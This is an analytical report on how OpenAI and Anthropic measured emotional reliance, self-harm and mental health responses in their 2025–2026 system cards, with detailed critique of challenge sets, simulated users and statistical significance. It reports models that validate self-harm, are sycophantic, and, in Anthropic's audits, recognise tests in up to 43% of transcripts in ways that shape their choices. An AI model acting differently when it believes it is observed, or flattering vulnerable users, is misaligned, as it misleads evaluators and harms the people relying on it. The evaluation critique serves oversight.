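The October model scored 47 percentage points higher than the August model on the emotional reliance conversations, a difference too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 independent conversations, the margin of error would be about three points for the August score and one point for the October score.

OpenAI described the result in two ways, which makes it less clear what doing better means. In the addendum, a reply passes if it contains no disallowed content. In the post, OpenAI rounds the same scores down to 50% and 97% and describes them as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior". These standards are different: if Marta tells the model that she has cancelled dinner to talk to it, a bland reply that ignores the remark might contain nothing disallowed, but a clinician would hardly want it. Without the policy,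 outsiders can't tell which standard the grader applied.

In its post of 26 August, OpenAI said GPT-5 had shown "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. It gave no figure, so readers could not tell how often the model still failed. On the later test, the August version failed almost half the time. GPT-5 may still have improved on its predecessor in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.

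### How choosing past failures can exaggerate a gain

OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, so the challenge set can distort both the error rate and the measured improvement from one model to the next.

If an old model badly handles 1,000 of 10,000 conversations in which users show signs of attachment, its failure rate is 10%. If engineers then build a test from 500 of those failures and 500 conversations that the model handled well, and the model behaves the same way on the test, it scores 50%.

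They then test a new model that also handles 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations badly, but its failures are spread evenly across the conversations instead of falling where the old model's did. It scores about 90% on the test. Failures on the test drop from 500 to 100, but users get as many bad replies as before.

Now suppose the new model really is better and fails in only 500 of the 10,000 conversations. It scores 95% on the test, where failures fall from 500 to 50, a tenfold improvement when the true improvement is twofold.

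This happens because engineers searched for the old model's weak spots but not for the new one's. The exaggeration is smaller if both models struggle with the same conversations, and it disappears if the new model's failures match the old one's exactly. A developer could check for it by testing both models on a random sample of relevant conversations, or by searching for the new model's failures as thoroughly as the old one's.

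OpenAI's training may have widened the gap further. The company used its taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. Training a model on desired behaviour is reasonable, but a test is more convincing if the model was not trained on the test conversations or close copies of them. OpenAI did not disclose whether it had kept the test conversations out of training.

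### The evidence from real traffic and clinicians

The post gave two other estimates of the improvement on emotional reliance, one from real traffic and one from clinicians' ratings of replies in challenging conversations.

| Evidence | October model compared with | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on the challenge set | August version of GPT-5 | 95%, calculated from the scores |
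| OpenAI's estimate from real traffic | August version of GPT-5 | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings (507 responses) | GPT-4o | 42% |

The estimate from real traffic has the same starting point as the automated test and is closer to what users experienced. It shows an 80% fall, which is a fivefold reduction, compared with about twentyfold on the challenge set. The gap is consistent with the choice of cases having exaggerated the gain, but it could also have other causes, such as errors in detecting the relevant conversations.

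The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-5 had already improved on GPT-4o by August, as OpenAI claimed, the clinicians should have found a larger improvement than the automated test did. They may have rated different conversations from those in the automated test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They may also have set a higher standard than OpenAI's grader.

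OpenAI enlisted more than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and some gave general advice, so the total does not show how many people judged the results. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving emotional reliance, suicide and self-harm, and other severe mental health symptoms.

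OpenAI called the clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement "fair", but some of it would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree on 68% of them. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that clinicians approved, so outsiders can't calculate how far the agreement exceeded chance. Because clinicians disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the replies they rated, a score of 97.6% can't mean that they would approve almost every reply.

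OpenAI published one example of a strengthened reply on emotional reliance, in which a user says they prefer talking to AI over people. The model responds that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and encourages contact with others. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this question invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot, though a therapist might ask something similar to find out what is missing from a person's friendships. With only one example, it is difficult to tell which replies OpenAI considers acceptable.

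ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, so the post's estimate that 0.15% of them showed signs of "potentially heightened" attachment corresponds to at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI did not say that these people were emotionally reliant, and it cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

### What OpenAI withheld

The addendum is three pages long, and emotional reliance takes up one bullet point and one row of a table. OpenAI did not publish the text of the policy or the test conversations. It had good reasons not to publish real users' messages, and a public test is easier to train for. But it could have released the policy with a few invented conversations and replies that had passed and failed. Outside clinicians could then have judged whether the standard was sensible.

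The addendum does not give the number of cases, and the post gives only a minimum. OpenAI also did not report how many of the conversations involved mild attachment and how many involved someone who had withdrawn from other people. A model could raise its average by improving on the mild cases without improving on the severe ones.

The grader's error rate matters most when scores are close to perfect. At a score of 0.976, the grader fails about 24 replies in every 1,000. If it misses half of the bad replies, the true number of bad replies is 48. If it catches every bad reply but wrongly fails 2% of good ones, about 20 of the 24 are false alarms and only four are bad. Either error could make a difference of one or two points between later models meaningless, though neither would cast doubt on the large rise from August to October. OpenAI could have measured these errors by having clinicians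 grade a sample of the same replies. It had reported such a check in the GPT-5 card for its grader of factual claims, which agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time.

OpenAI's one follow-up commitment that outsiders could check was to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It did not set a minimum score for release, even though it had promised in May to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these because its tools would keep changing. Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year to show whether the harms had become less common, but the company had promised only more testing, not new estimates of prevalence.

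## November 2025 to late 2026: OpenAI's scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI had promised to make emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests, and did so with its next model, GPT-5.1, on 12 November 2025. Over the following year it published results for more than 15 models and updates. Three times, the new everyday chat model scored worse than the version it replaced. OpenAI released it each time, describing the regression as slight or the two models as largely comparable.

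### GPT-5.1 and a promise to investigate

GPT-5.1 came in two versions, Instant for everyday chat and Thinking for harder problems. On OpenAI's fixed set of difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant had a safe-response rate of 0.945, compared with 0.986 for the October model it replaced. Its failures rose nearly fourfold, from 14 to 55 per 1,000 replies. OpenAI called this increase "slight". GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.785, down from 0.812 for its predecessor, so it failed on more than one reply in five.

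OpenAI also compared the models in A/B tests on live users. GPT-5.1 Instant again appeared to do worse than the October model, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the result. The estimates had wide error bars because bad replies in sensitive conversations are rare and the A/B tests were small. The live result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the offline test, which makes a real regression more likely. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August model in both kinds of test.

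OpenAI said it was "further investigating" how the models handled emotional reliance. It said it would keep measuring this after launch and use the results to help decide whether to add protections, such as routing some conversations to a safer model. It set no date for reporting its findings. Its March, May and August 2026 cards for later chat models do not report what the investigation found or whether users of GPT-5.1 Instant received more bad replies than before.

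The November scores also differ from those OpenAI had published 16 days earlier. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 in the October addendum and 0.688 in the November card, while the October model's score rose only from 0.976 to 0.986, so the improvement between the two models shrank from 47 percentage points to 30. OpenAI identifies the August version by its date, so the model had presumably not changed, and it described the test as the one it had introduced in October. It did not explain the different scores.

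### A test with simulated users

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 3 March, introduced a simulated-user test for emotional reliance. The tested model now writes every reply in the conversation instead of only the last one.

Simulated users are a real improvement for studying a harm that develops slowly, because their messages depend on the model's earlier replies. A simulated user like Marta might begin by saying that she has cancelled dinner to stay in and talk. If one model suggests that she ring her sister, her next message might be about their quarrel. If another tells her that it loves their evenings together, she might ask it to promise never to leave, and that model then has a harder conversation to handle, partly because of its own reply.

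OpenAI described its simulated users as "realistic, yet adversarial", meaning they try to draw out bad replies. It did not disclose which model plays them, what situations they describe or how many turns a conversation lasts. It also did not report checking whether they behave like people attached to a chatbot. A simulated user who argues and provokes may be a poor stand-in for someone like Marta, who would probably be friendly and grateful.

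The grader checks every reply from the tested model, and the score is the share that stay within policy. This makes it hard to tell how many conversations contain a failure. Suppose each conversation has 20 replies and a model scores 0.95. If failures occur at random, about 64% of conversations contain at least one. If each conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad, only 5% do. The model would also score 0.95 if it broke policy only in the last reply of every conversation. This last pattern matters most for emotional reliance, because a model that breaks policy after long pressure would harm the users who talk to it longest. OpenAI could show which pattern occurs by publishing the share of conversations with any failure and the turn at which the first one occurs.

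In the March card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on the new test, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992. OpenAI said the simulated users had been especially useful where older tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. GPT-5.3 Instant's score left little room for improvement on the new test as well.

### Why scores from different cards cannot be joined

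OpenAI tested several of the same models again for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card published on 6 August about updates to ChatGPT's models. The table below gives the everyday chat models' emotional reliance scores from all four cards. Only the November column comes from the fixed test.

| Model | November 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
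|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (August) | 0.688 | | | |
| GPT-5 Instant (October) | 0.986 | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | 0.952 | 0.992 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | | | | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | | | | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | | | | 0.961 |
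| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | | | | 0.965 |

GPT-5.1 Instant has the same score in November and March, apparently by coincidence, since the two tests differ. Between March and May, the test's name and description stayed the same, but the model's score rose from 0.945 to 0.976, a drop from 55 to 24 failures per 1,000 replies. GPT-5.1 Instant failed only slightly more often than GPT-5.2 Instant in March, but three times as often in May.

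Comparing scores across cards can therefore get the direction of a trend wrong. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.952 in the March card and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 in the May card, which would suggest that the newer model is safer. Within the May card, however, the newer model scored lower than the older one, at 0.963 against 0.992.

OpenAI warned in May that scores "may vary slightly" from those it had published at launch, because it tests the latest version of each older model and because results vary from run to run. In August it gave a much broader warning that readers should not generally treat scores from earlier cards as comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores on the simulated-user test for self-harm, 0.924 in May and 0.816 in August, suggest how large the effect of such changes can be.

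A developer has good reasons to revise a test, especially one that models have nearly mastered. OpenAI also retests older models, which makes the comparison within each card fair. But it drops the oldest models as it adds new ones, so no card compares the GPT-5.6 models with the October 2025 model that OpenAI had presented as a major improvement. OpenAI could keep a longer record by also running every new model on one unchanged version of the test.

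### The fall from 0.995 to 0.963

The May card contains the sharpest drop in the series. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 on emotional reliance, against 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced. Failures rose from 5 to 37 per 1,000 replies. OpenAI wrote that the regression was "not statistically significant" and that the two models were "largely comparable".

By convention, a difference between two models' scores is usually called statistically significant if equally good models would differ that much by chance less than 5% of the time. Whether a given difference meets this standard depends on how much data was used to measure it.

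If OpenAI had graded 400 unrelated replies from each model, the published rates imply that GPT-5.3 Instant would have failed about 2 times and GPT-5.5 Instant about 15. If the models were equally good, each of those 17 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, like a coin toss. Seventeen tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 2 only about once in 425 attempts, so the difference would be highly significant. It would stop being significant below about 150 replies per model by the simplest approximation, or below a little over 200 by a stricter calculation.

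OpenAI's conclusion can therefore be correct only if the test was small or if the replies were not independent of one another. The second is quite plausible, because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. For example, OpenAI might have collected 1,000 replies per model from 50 conversations of 20 replies each. If all 37 failures came from two conversations, and the older model's five failures came from one, the comparison would be between two bad conversations and one, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

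Readers cannot tell which explanation applies, because the card doesn't give the number of conversations or their length. For the fixed tests in the same card, OpenAI said it used an exact paired McNemar test, which compares two models on the same conversations and counts only those where one model passes and the other fails. That test is hard to apply to conversations with simulated users, which diverge after the first reply, and OpenAI did not say what it used instead.

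A statistically nonsignificant result also doesn't show that two models are equally safe. If the test was equivalent to 100 independent replies per model, the data would be compatible with GPT-5.5 Instant failing anywhere from slightly less often to about seven percentage points more often. "Largely comparable" is too reassuring for a range that wide. It would have been more accurate to say the test was too small to rule out a serious regression.

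The August card makes chance a less likely explanation. When OpenAI tested both models again, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.987 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.965, so the newer model again did worse, with nearly three times as many failures. The second run may have reused some scenarios, so it may not be entirely new evidence. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June brought the score back up to 0.988 and 0.989, which suggests that any regression at launch lasted only weeks. OpenAI did not say whether it had aimed the updates at this problem.

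Scores fell in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.961 and 0.965. Sol failed 39 times per 1,000 replies, compared with 11 for the June update. OpenAI again described the two as largely comparable, except on self-harm, where Sol's score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop.

These two results allow a rough estimate of the tests' size. At the usual 5% level, a fall from 0.967 to 0.901 is significant with about 110 or more independent replies per model, and a fall from 0.989 to 0.961 with about 240 or more. If the self-harm and emotional reliance tests were equally large, each probably had the statistical power of 110 to 240 independent replies per model, however many replies OpenAI graded. A test of that size can detect a sharp decline in the model's behaviour but would miss many smaller changes.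 To have an 80% chance of detecting that failures had doubled from 5 to 10 per 1,000, OpenAI would need about 4,700 independent replies from each model.

OpenAI also had evidence from live tests. In both May and August it reported no increase in undesirable replies on emotional reliance during these tests. In March it had reported this only for self-harm. Live tests cover ordinary use, so they could reasonably outweigh a poor score on deliberately difficult conversations. But OpenAI had explained in November that such tests were small and bad replies very rare, and a small test will often miss a real increase. In November it had given the direction of each live result and its confidence in it. The later cards give only one sentence without figures, followed by a promise to "investigate the disparities" between offline and live results. That promise appears in the March, May and August cards,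 and none of them reports what OpenAI learned.

### The reasoning models and the forecasts from simulated deployment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers the first release of the GPT-5.6 family and compares it with earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On the simulated-user test for emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.857, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.953 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.985. GPT-5.5 then fell to 0.915, or 85 failures per 1,000 replies, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its mental health score fell more, from 0.985 to 0.820. The three GPT-5.6 models regained much of the loss on emotional reliance, scoring 0.953 (Sol), 0.976 (Terra) and 0.957 (Luna), but none matched GPT-5.4 Thinking. The card does not discuss these results.

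In the same card, OpenAI used a method called deployment simulation to predict, before release, how often a new model would break its policies in ordinary use. It had tried an experimental form of the method for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated grader then looked for violations. The sample was limited to text-only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

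Because the sample resembles everyday traffic, it can be used to estimate prevalence, which a challenge set cannot provide. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It also ran the simulation with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the predicted rates with that model's actual rates. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the simulation would typically predict about 8 or 12. Errors were larger for rarer kinds of violation.

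OpenAI found two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and disallowed replies on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold that allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once, so one of the two changes could well be due to chance. OpenAI's written account of the forecasts does not mention emotional reliance.

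The mental health result is still useful for judging the other tests. With simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on mental health fell by 95% compared with GPT-5.5, from 180 to 9 per 1,000 replies. In the simulated deployment, they fell by only about 40%. OpenAI's October 2025 results for emotional reliance also improved much more on selected hard cases than in live traffic. A change on the simulated-user test, in either direction, may therefore not be the same size in ordinary use.

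Even a change from 0.03% to 0.02% needs roughly 135,000 replies from each model to reach significance at OpenAI's 10% standard. Unlike a small A/B test, a simulation can provide that many at moderate cost and without exposing anyone to the new model.

The method is limited for studying emotional reliance, though, because the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that the old model conducted. If GPT-5.6 Sol were more likely than GPT-5.5 to encourage Marta to talk every night, the simulation would not show it, since it reuses GPT-5.5's conversations with her. It could still detect whether the new model replies badly to people who are already attached.

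OpenAI also could not check its previous forecast, because it had changed the simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 card to fairly compare those predictions with what happened after release. It said it would make such checks a priority for future cards. If it does, outsiders will be able to see for the first time whether a risk estimate in a card proved accurate.

### Tests for users under 18

The August card added separate tests for users under 18, almost a year after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The company applies stricter rules, including on emotional reliance, when it knows or predicts that a user is a minor. OpenAI says it trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and to encourage them to talk to parents, teachers and other trusted people. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take breaks during long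 sessions.

On the under-18 test for emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 and Luna 0.927, while the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.937. Emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which either new model did worse than the June update. The under-18 scores are lower than the adult ones, but OpenAI grades replies to teenagers by a stricter policy and built the under-18 tests from difficult examples in real traffic rather than from simulated conversations, so the gap doesn't mean that the models treat teenagers worse.

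OpenAI again omitted the sample sizes. It wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, but on eating disorders Sol scored 0.808 and the June update 0.635. That gap of 17 percentage points would normally be significant with about 50 cases per model. Either OpenAI meant the statement to apply to only some categories, or the eating disorder test was very small. If the emotional reliance test also had about 50 cases, Sol's score of 0.921 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

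A good score also applies only to teenagers whom OpenAI identifies as minors. If the age-prediction system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, ChatGPT applies the adult rules, and a test that assumes the correct age doesn't count that failure. To estimate how well ChatGPT protects minors, a reader would need to know both how often the system mistakes them for adults and how the model behaves when the system identifies them correctly.

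Outside testers were soon more critical. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that the campaign group Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas after extensive testing.

### GPT-6 and the always-on agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported progress on every wellbeing test. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated-user tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It also did better in all six categories for users under 18, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI attributed the greater consistency with teenagers to the under-18 rules now being part of the main training process after pretraining.

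OpenAI also stated its policy more plainly in this card than in earlier ones, writing that for users of all ages the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". An outside clinician could apply that standard to a conversation more easily than a rule against "disallowed content", though clinicians might still disagree about what counts as encouragement.

OpenAI also described a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. It tested Astra with this safeguard on self-harm and violence, where a single message might not reveal what a person intends. Emotional reliance would be an obvious next use, because its signs are also spread across conversations. But OpenAI would have to monitor people's friendships and habits over long periods, which many users might find more intrusive than the problem justifies.

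On 22 September OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In the simulated-user tests, neither differed significantly from its GPT-5.6 counterpart. If those tests were the same size as in August, either model could still be considerably better or worse than its counterpart. Both models improved on emotional reliance in the under-18 tests.

The next day OpenAI released a public test, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. Most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, and OpenAI wanted to cover everyday conversations too, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. Outsiders can run the test on any model they can use, so they need not rely on the developer's figures.

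OpenAI has since used MentalHealthBench alongside its own tests. Two cards published in October 2026 include it with the simulated-user and under-18 tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of those models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for new versions of Astra and Sol, followed on 17 November.

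The clearest gap in the GPT-6 Astra card is that its appendix on dots contains no test of emotional reliance. Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own computer in the cloud, handles recurring work and follows up with its user through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. The appendix covers hostile instructions hidden in emails, unauthorised actions, evasion of monitoring, and biological and cyber risks.

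The simulated-user test examines how a model replies within a conversation, but dots can also follow up with the user later. If one texted Marta each evening to ask about her day, she would no longer have to seek out the conversation. OpenAI could argue that dots are mainly for work and that it had already tested the underlying model, but a test of replies would not measure the effect of those extra messages.

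OpenAI already has a technique that could help. To test whether long-running work makes dots less obedient, it gave the model simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year, along with a clock and the ability to wait. A similar test with a simulated user could run through months of evening messages in a short time and record whether the agent contacts the user more often, discourages other plans or responds differently as the user withdraws. The user would still be artificial, and OpenAI noted that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks under the one-year budget. Even so, this test would come much closer than a single simulated conversation to the months over which an attachment like Marta's develops.

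## 2025 and 2026: what Anthropic's cards report on user wellbeing

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not give emotional reliance its own score. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published test results on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. It also scored sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and support for users' autonomy as part of a much wider audit of the model's behaviour. These tests would not cover Marta's situation on most evenings, since she is lonely but not in crisis or deluded. Anthropic has learned more about people like her from studies of real conversations, which it published separately from its cards.

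### How the tests entered the cards

The earliest of these measures was sycophancy, which Anthropic looked for in its May 2025 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, alongside traits such as deception and hidden goals. By the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic was also testing whether a model encourages delusional thinking.

By February 2026, Anthropic was also reporting tests for mental health crises. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that month, had a section called "User wellbeing evaluations" that covered child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, covered suicide and self-harm and disordered eating under the heading "Mental health evaluations", and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 kept those two topics a month later. None of these headings covers companionship or dependence. In a separate post on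 protecting users, Anthropic likewise focused on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy.

In the 9 June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed "some regressions" in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. Anthropic said it was also working on the problem in training, so readers could look for an improvement in the next model.

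The cards also contain a "model welfare assessment", which concerns the possible wellbeing of Claude itself rather than that of users. For example, Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances and looks for signs of distress during training. In the September card, this assessment takes up 27 pages, compared with four for the mental health tests. Some of that length is charts and interview results, so the page counts are a poor guide to how much work went into each.

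### Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating

For the September card, Anthropic tested replies to single messages in seven languages. For suicide and self-harm, it also tested whole conversations. Its policy experts wrote instructions describing a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, according to a rubric for that risk. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or say who or what applied it.

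Anthropic ran each test on claude.ai with its system prompt, and without a system prompt on the API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products. The table below gives the pass rates for the new model and its predecessor, which Anthropic calls Mythos on the API and Fable on claude.ai.

| Test | Mythos 5 (API) | Mythos 5.1 (API) | Fable 5 (claude.ai) | Fable 5.1 (claude.ai) |
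|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.67% (±0.22) | 99.30% (±0.34) | 99.91% (±0.11) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 54% (±14) | 60% (±14) | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Disordered eating, single messages | 97.88% (±0.66) | 95.69% (±0.96) | 99.64% (±0.24) | 99.43% (±0.36) |

A score of 60% from Anthropic can't be compared directly with OpenAI's scores, most of which are above 90%, because OpenAI counts replies and Anthropic counts conversations. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures were random, a model that got 97.5% of its replies right would score about 60% on Anthropic's measure.

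The same model passed 60% of whole conversations without the system prompt and 94% with it, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. Much of the protection therefore comes from instructions that Anthropic adds on its own site. A company that builds a companion app on the API has to write its own instructions, which Anthropic encourages developers to do. The tests left out some protections that Anthropic applies to live products, such as real-time monitoring, so actual failure rates may be lower in both settings.

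Anthropic did not state how many conversations it used, but the test probably had around 50 for each of these models. If the reported margins of error are the usual 95% margins, a score of 60% with a margin of 14 points implies about 47 conversations, and 54% with the same margin implies about 49.

The September results cover too few conversations to show whether the training work Anthropic described in June succeeded. The rise from 54% to 60% is about three more good conversations out of 50, and the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. The fall from 100% to 94% on claude.ai is also about three conversations. Even a perfect score on 50 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

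Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts, and their comments are more informative than the scores. They found Mythos 5.1 more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm such as holding ice cubes. But it tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, and it sometimes reinforced users' fears about seeking help. It still directed these users to human support, but agreeing that a crisis line might let them down could make the chatbot seem safer to talk to. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to address these weaknesses, and reported that the change partly worked.

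Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 on single messages about disordered eating. However, its own figures suggest a regression on the API, where failures roughly doubled, from 21 to 43 per 1,000 replies. That increase of 2.2 percentage points exceeds the margin of error of about 1.2. On claude.ai, the difference between the models was small enough to be due to chance. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic listed disordered eating among the areas that pulled Mythos 5.1's overall safety score below that of Claude Opus 5.

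Anthropic's discussion of disordered eating also includes the remark that comes closest to addressing emotional reliance. Reviewers found the new model "less likely to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant". Anthropic considered this an improvement because it might encourage users to consider other sources of support. A grader could count such promises in any simulated conversation, including one with a user like Marta, but Anthropic did not report how often the model made them.

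Anthropic's cards often summarise user wellbeing by comparing the model with another. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, and in September it reported that Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to Opus 5's. A slow decline could go unnoticed in a series of such comparisons. The margins of error for Opus 5 imply that it was tested on about 100 conversations about suicide and self-harm, so a five-point fall could easily be due to chance. Three such falls in a row would add up to 15 points, even though each new model might fairly be called comparable to the last.

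### Sycophancy, delusions and autonomy in the audit

Anthropic measures sycophancy and encouragement of delusions through an automated behavioural audit. For the September card, an AI model acting as investigator probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator can play the user, set the system prompt, invent tool results and restart an unproductive conversation. Mythos 5 then scored the transcripts out of 10 on several dozen dimensions.

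In this audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat less sycophantic than earlier models and about as likely as recent ones to encourage delusions. It often did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 5 on supporting users' autonomy, which Anthropic defines as supporting "independent action and decision-making", and on being good for the user, which Anthropic defines as broadly supporting users' flourishing. Emotional reliance could affect both scores, but so could many other things. A lower autonomy score might mean that the model discouraged Marta from calling her sister, or that it took over a business decision.

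The averages would also hide a problem confined to a few scenarios. The judge scores every transcript on every dimension that could apply, so a conversation about personal finance also receives a score for harmful sexual content. If 20 of the 2,100 scenarios involved a lonely user, and a new model's sycophancy score rose from 2 to 8 there, the overall average would rise by less than 0.06 points. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, but even a comparison could miss this change. A separate average for conversations with lonely users would show it.

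Warmth is harder to interpret. Anthropic defines it as a positive attitude toward the user, including during disagreement, and calls Mythos 5.1 a regression from Mythos 5 because it was less warm. Few people want a cold assistant, but a friendlier model may also encourage heavier use, since participants in the MIT trial spent more time with the lively voice than with text. The audit doesn't measure whether a model's warmth draws users away from other people.

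Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long conversations, that most sessions are in English, and that simulated scenarios may unfold differently from real ones. The limited coverage of very long conversations matters most for emotional reliance.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and its card still includes the audit, as the section-by-section review in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. A LessWrong post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*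 (2026), objects that Anthropic says little about how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more careful with users it classifies as simulated, its scores will overstate how well it treats real ones.

### How Anthropic studies conversations without reading them

Studies of real use avoid that problem because they examine conversations that real users have already had. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid Claude.ai accounts. It focused on affective conversations, such as those in which people sought personal advice, counselling or company.

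Anthropic's researchers used a tool called Clio, which lets them count patterns without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes the prompts. As in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, a language model answers fixed questions about each transcript, such as whether Claude pushed back against the user or which category the conversation fits. The model, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, also summarises the topic in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a larger model writes a title and description for each group.

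If Marta complained about her sister, for example, Haiku might label the conversation "interpersonal advice" and "companionship" and write that the user discussed a family quarrel. The researchers would see the totals for those two categories and a description of a group of many similar conversations, but not her name or her words.

To check the classifier, three human raters labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, for example by submitting feedback. Their labels matched Claude's 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation and 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back. These figures support the broad totals but are less informative about rare categories such as companionship, since 100 conversations might include only a few examples. Users who submit feedback may also differ from those who do not.

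### What the June 2025 study found

The researchers removed requests for content, such as stories or blog posts, and very short role play. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most involved advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1%.

Anthropic also found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. It noted that people may speak more freely about difficult subjects if they don't expect judgement, but may also get used to a kind of unconditional support that friends and family rarely provide. Longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship. A reliance like Marta's could begin this way, but Anthropic did not report how often it happened.

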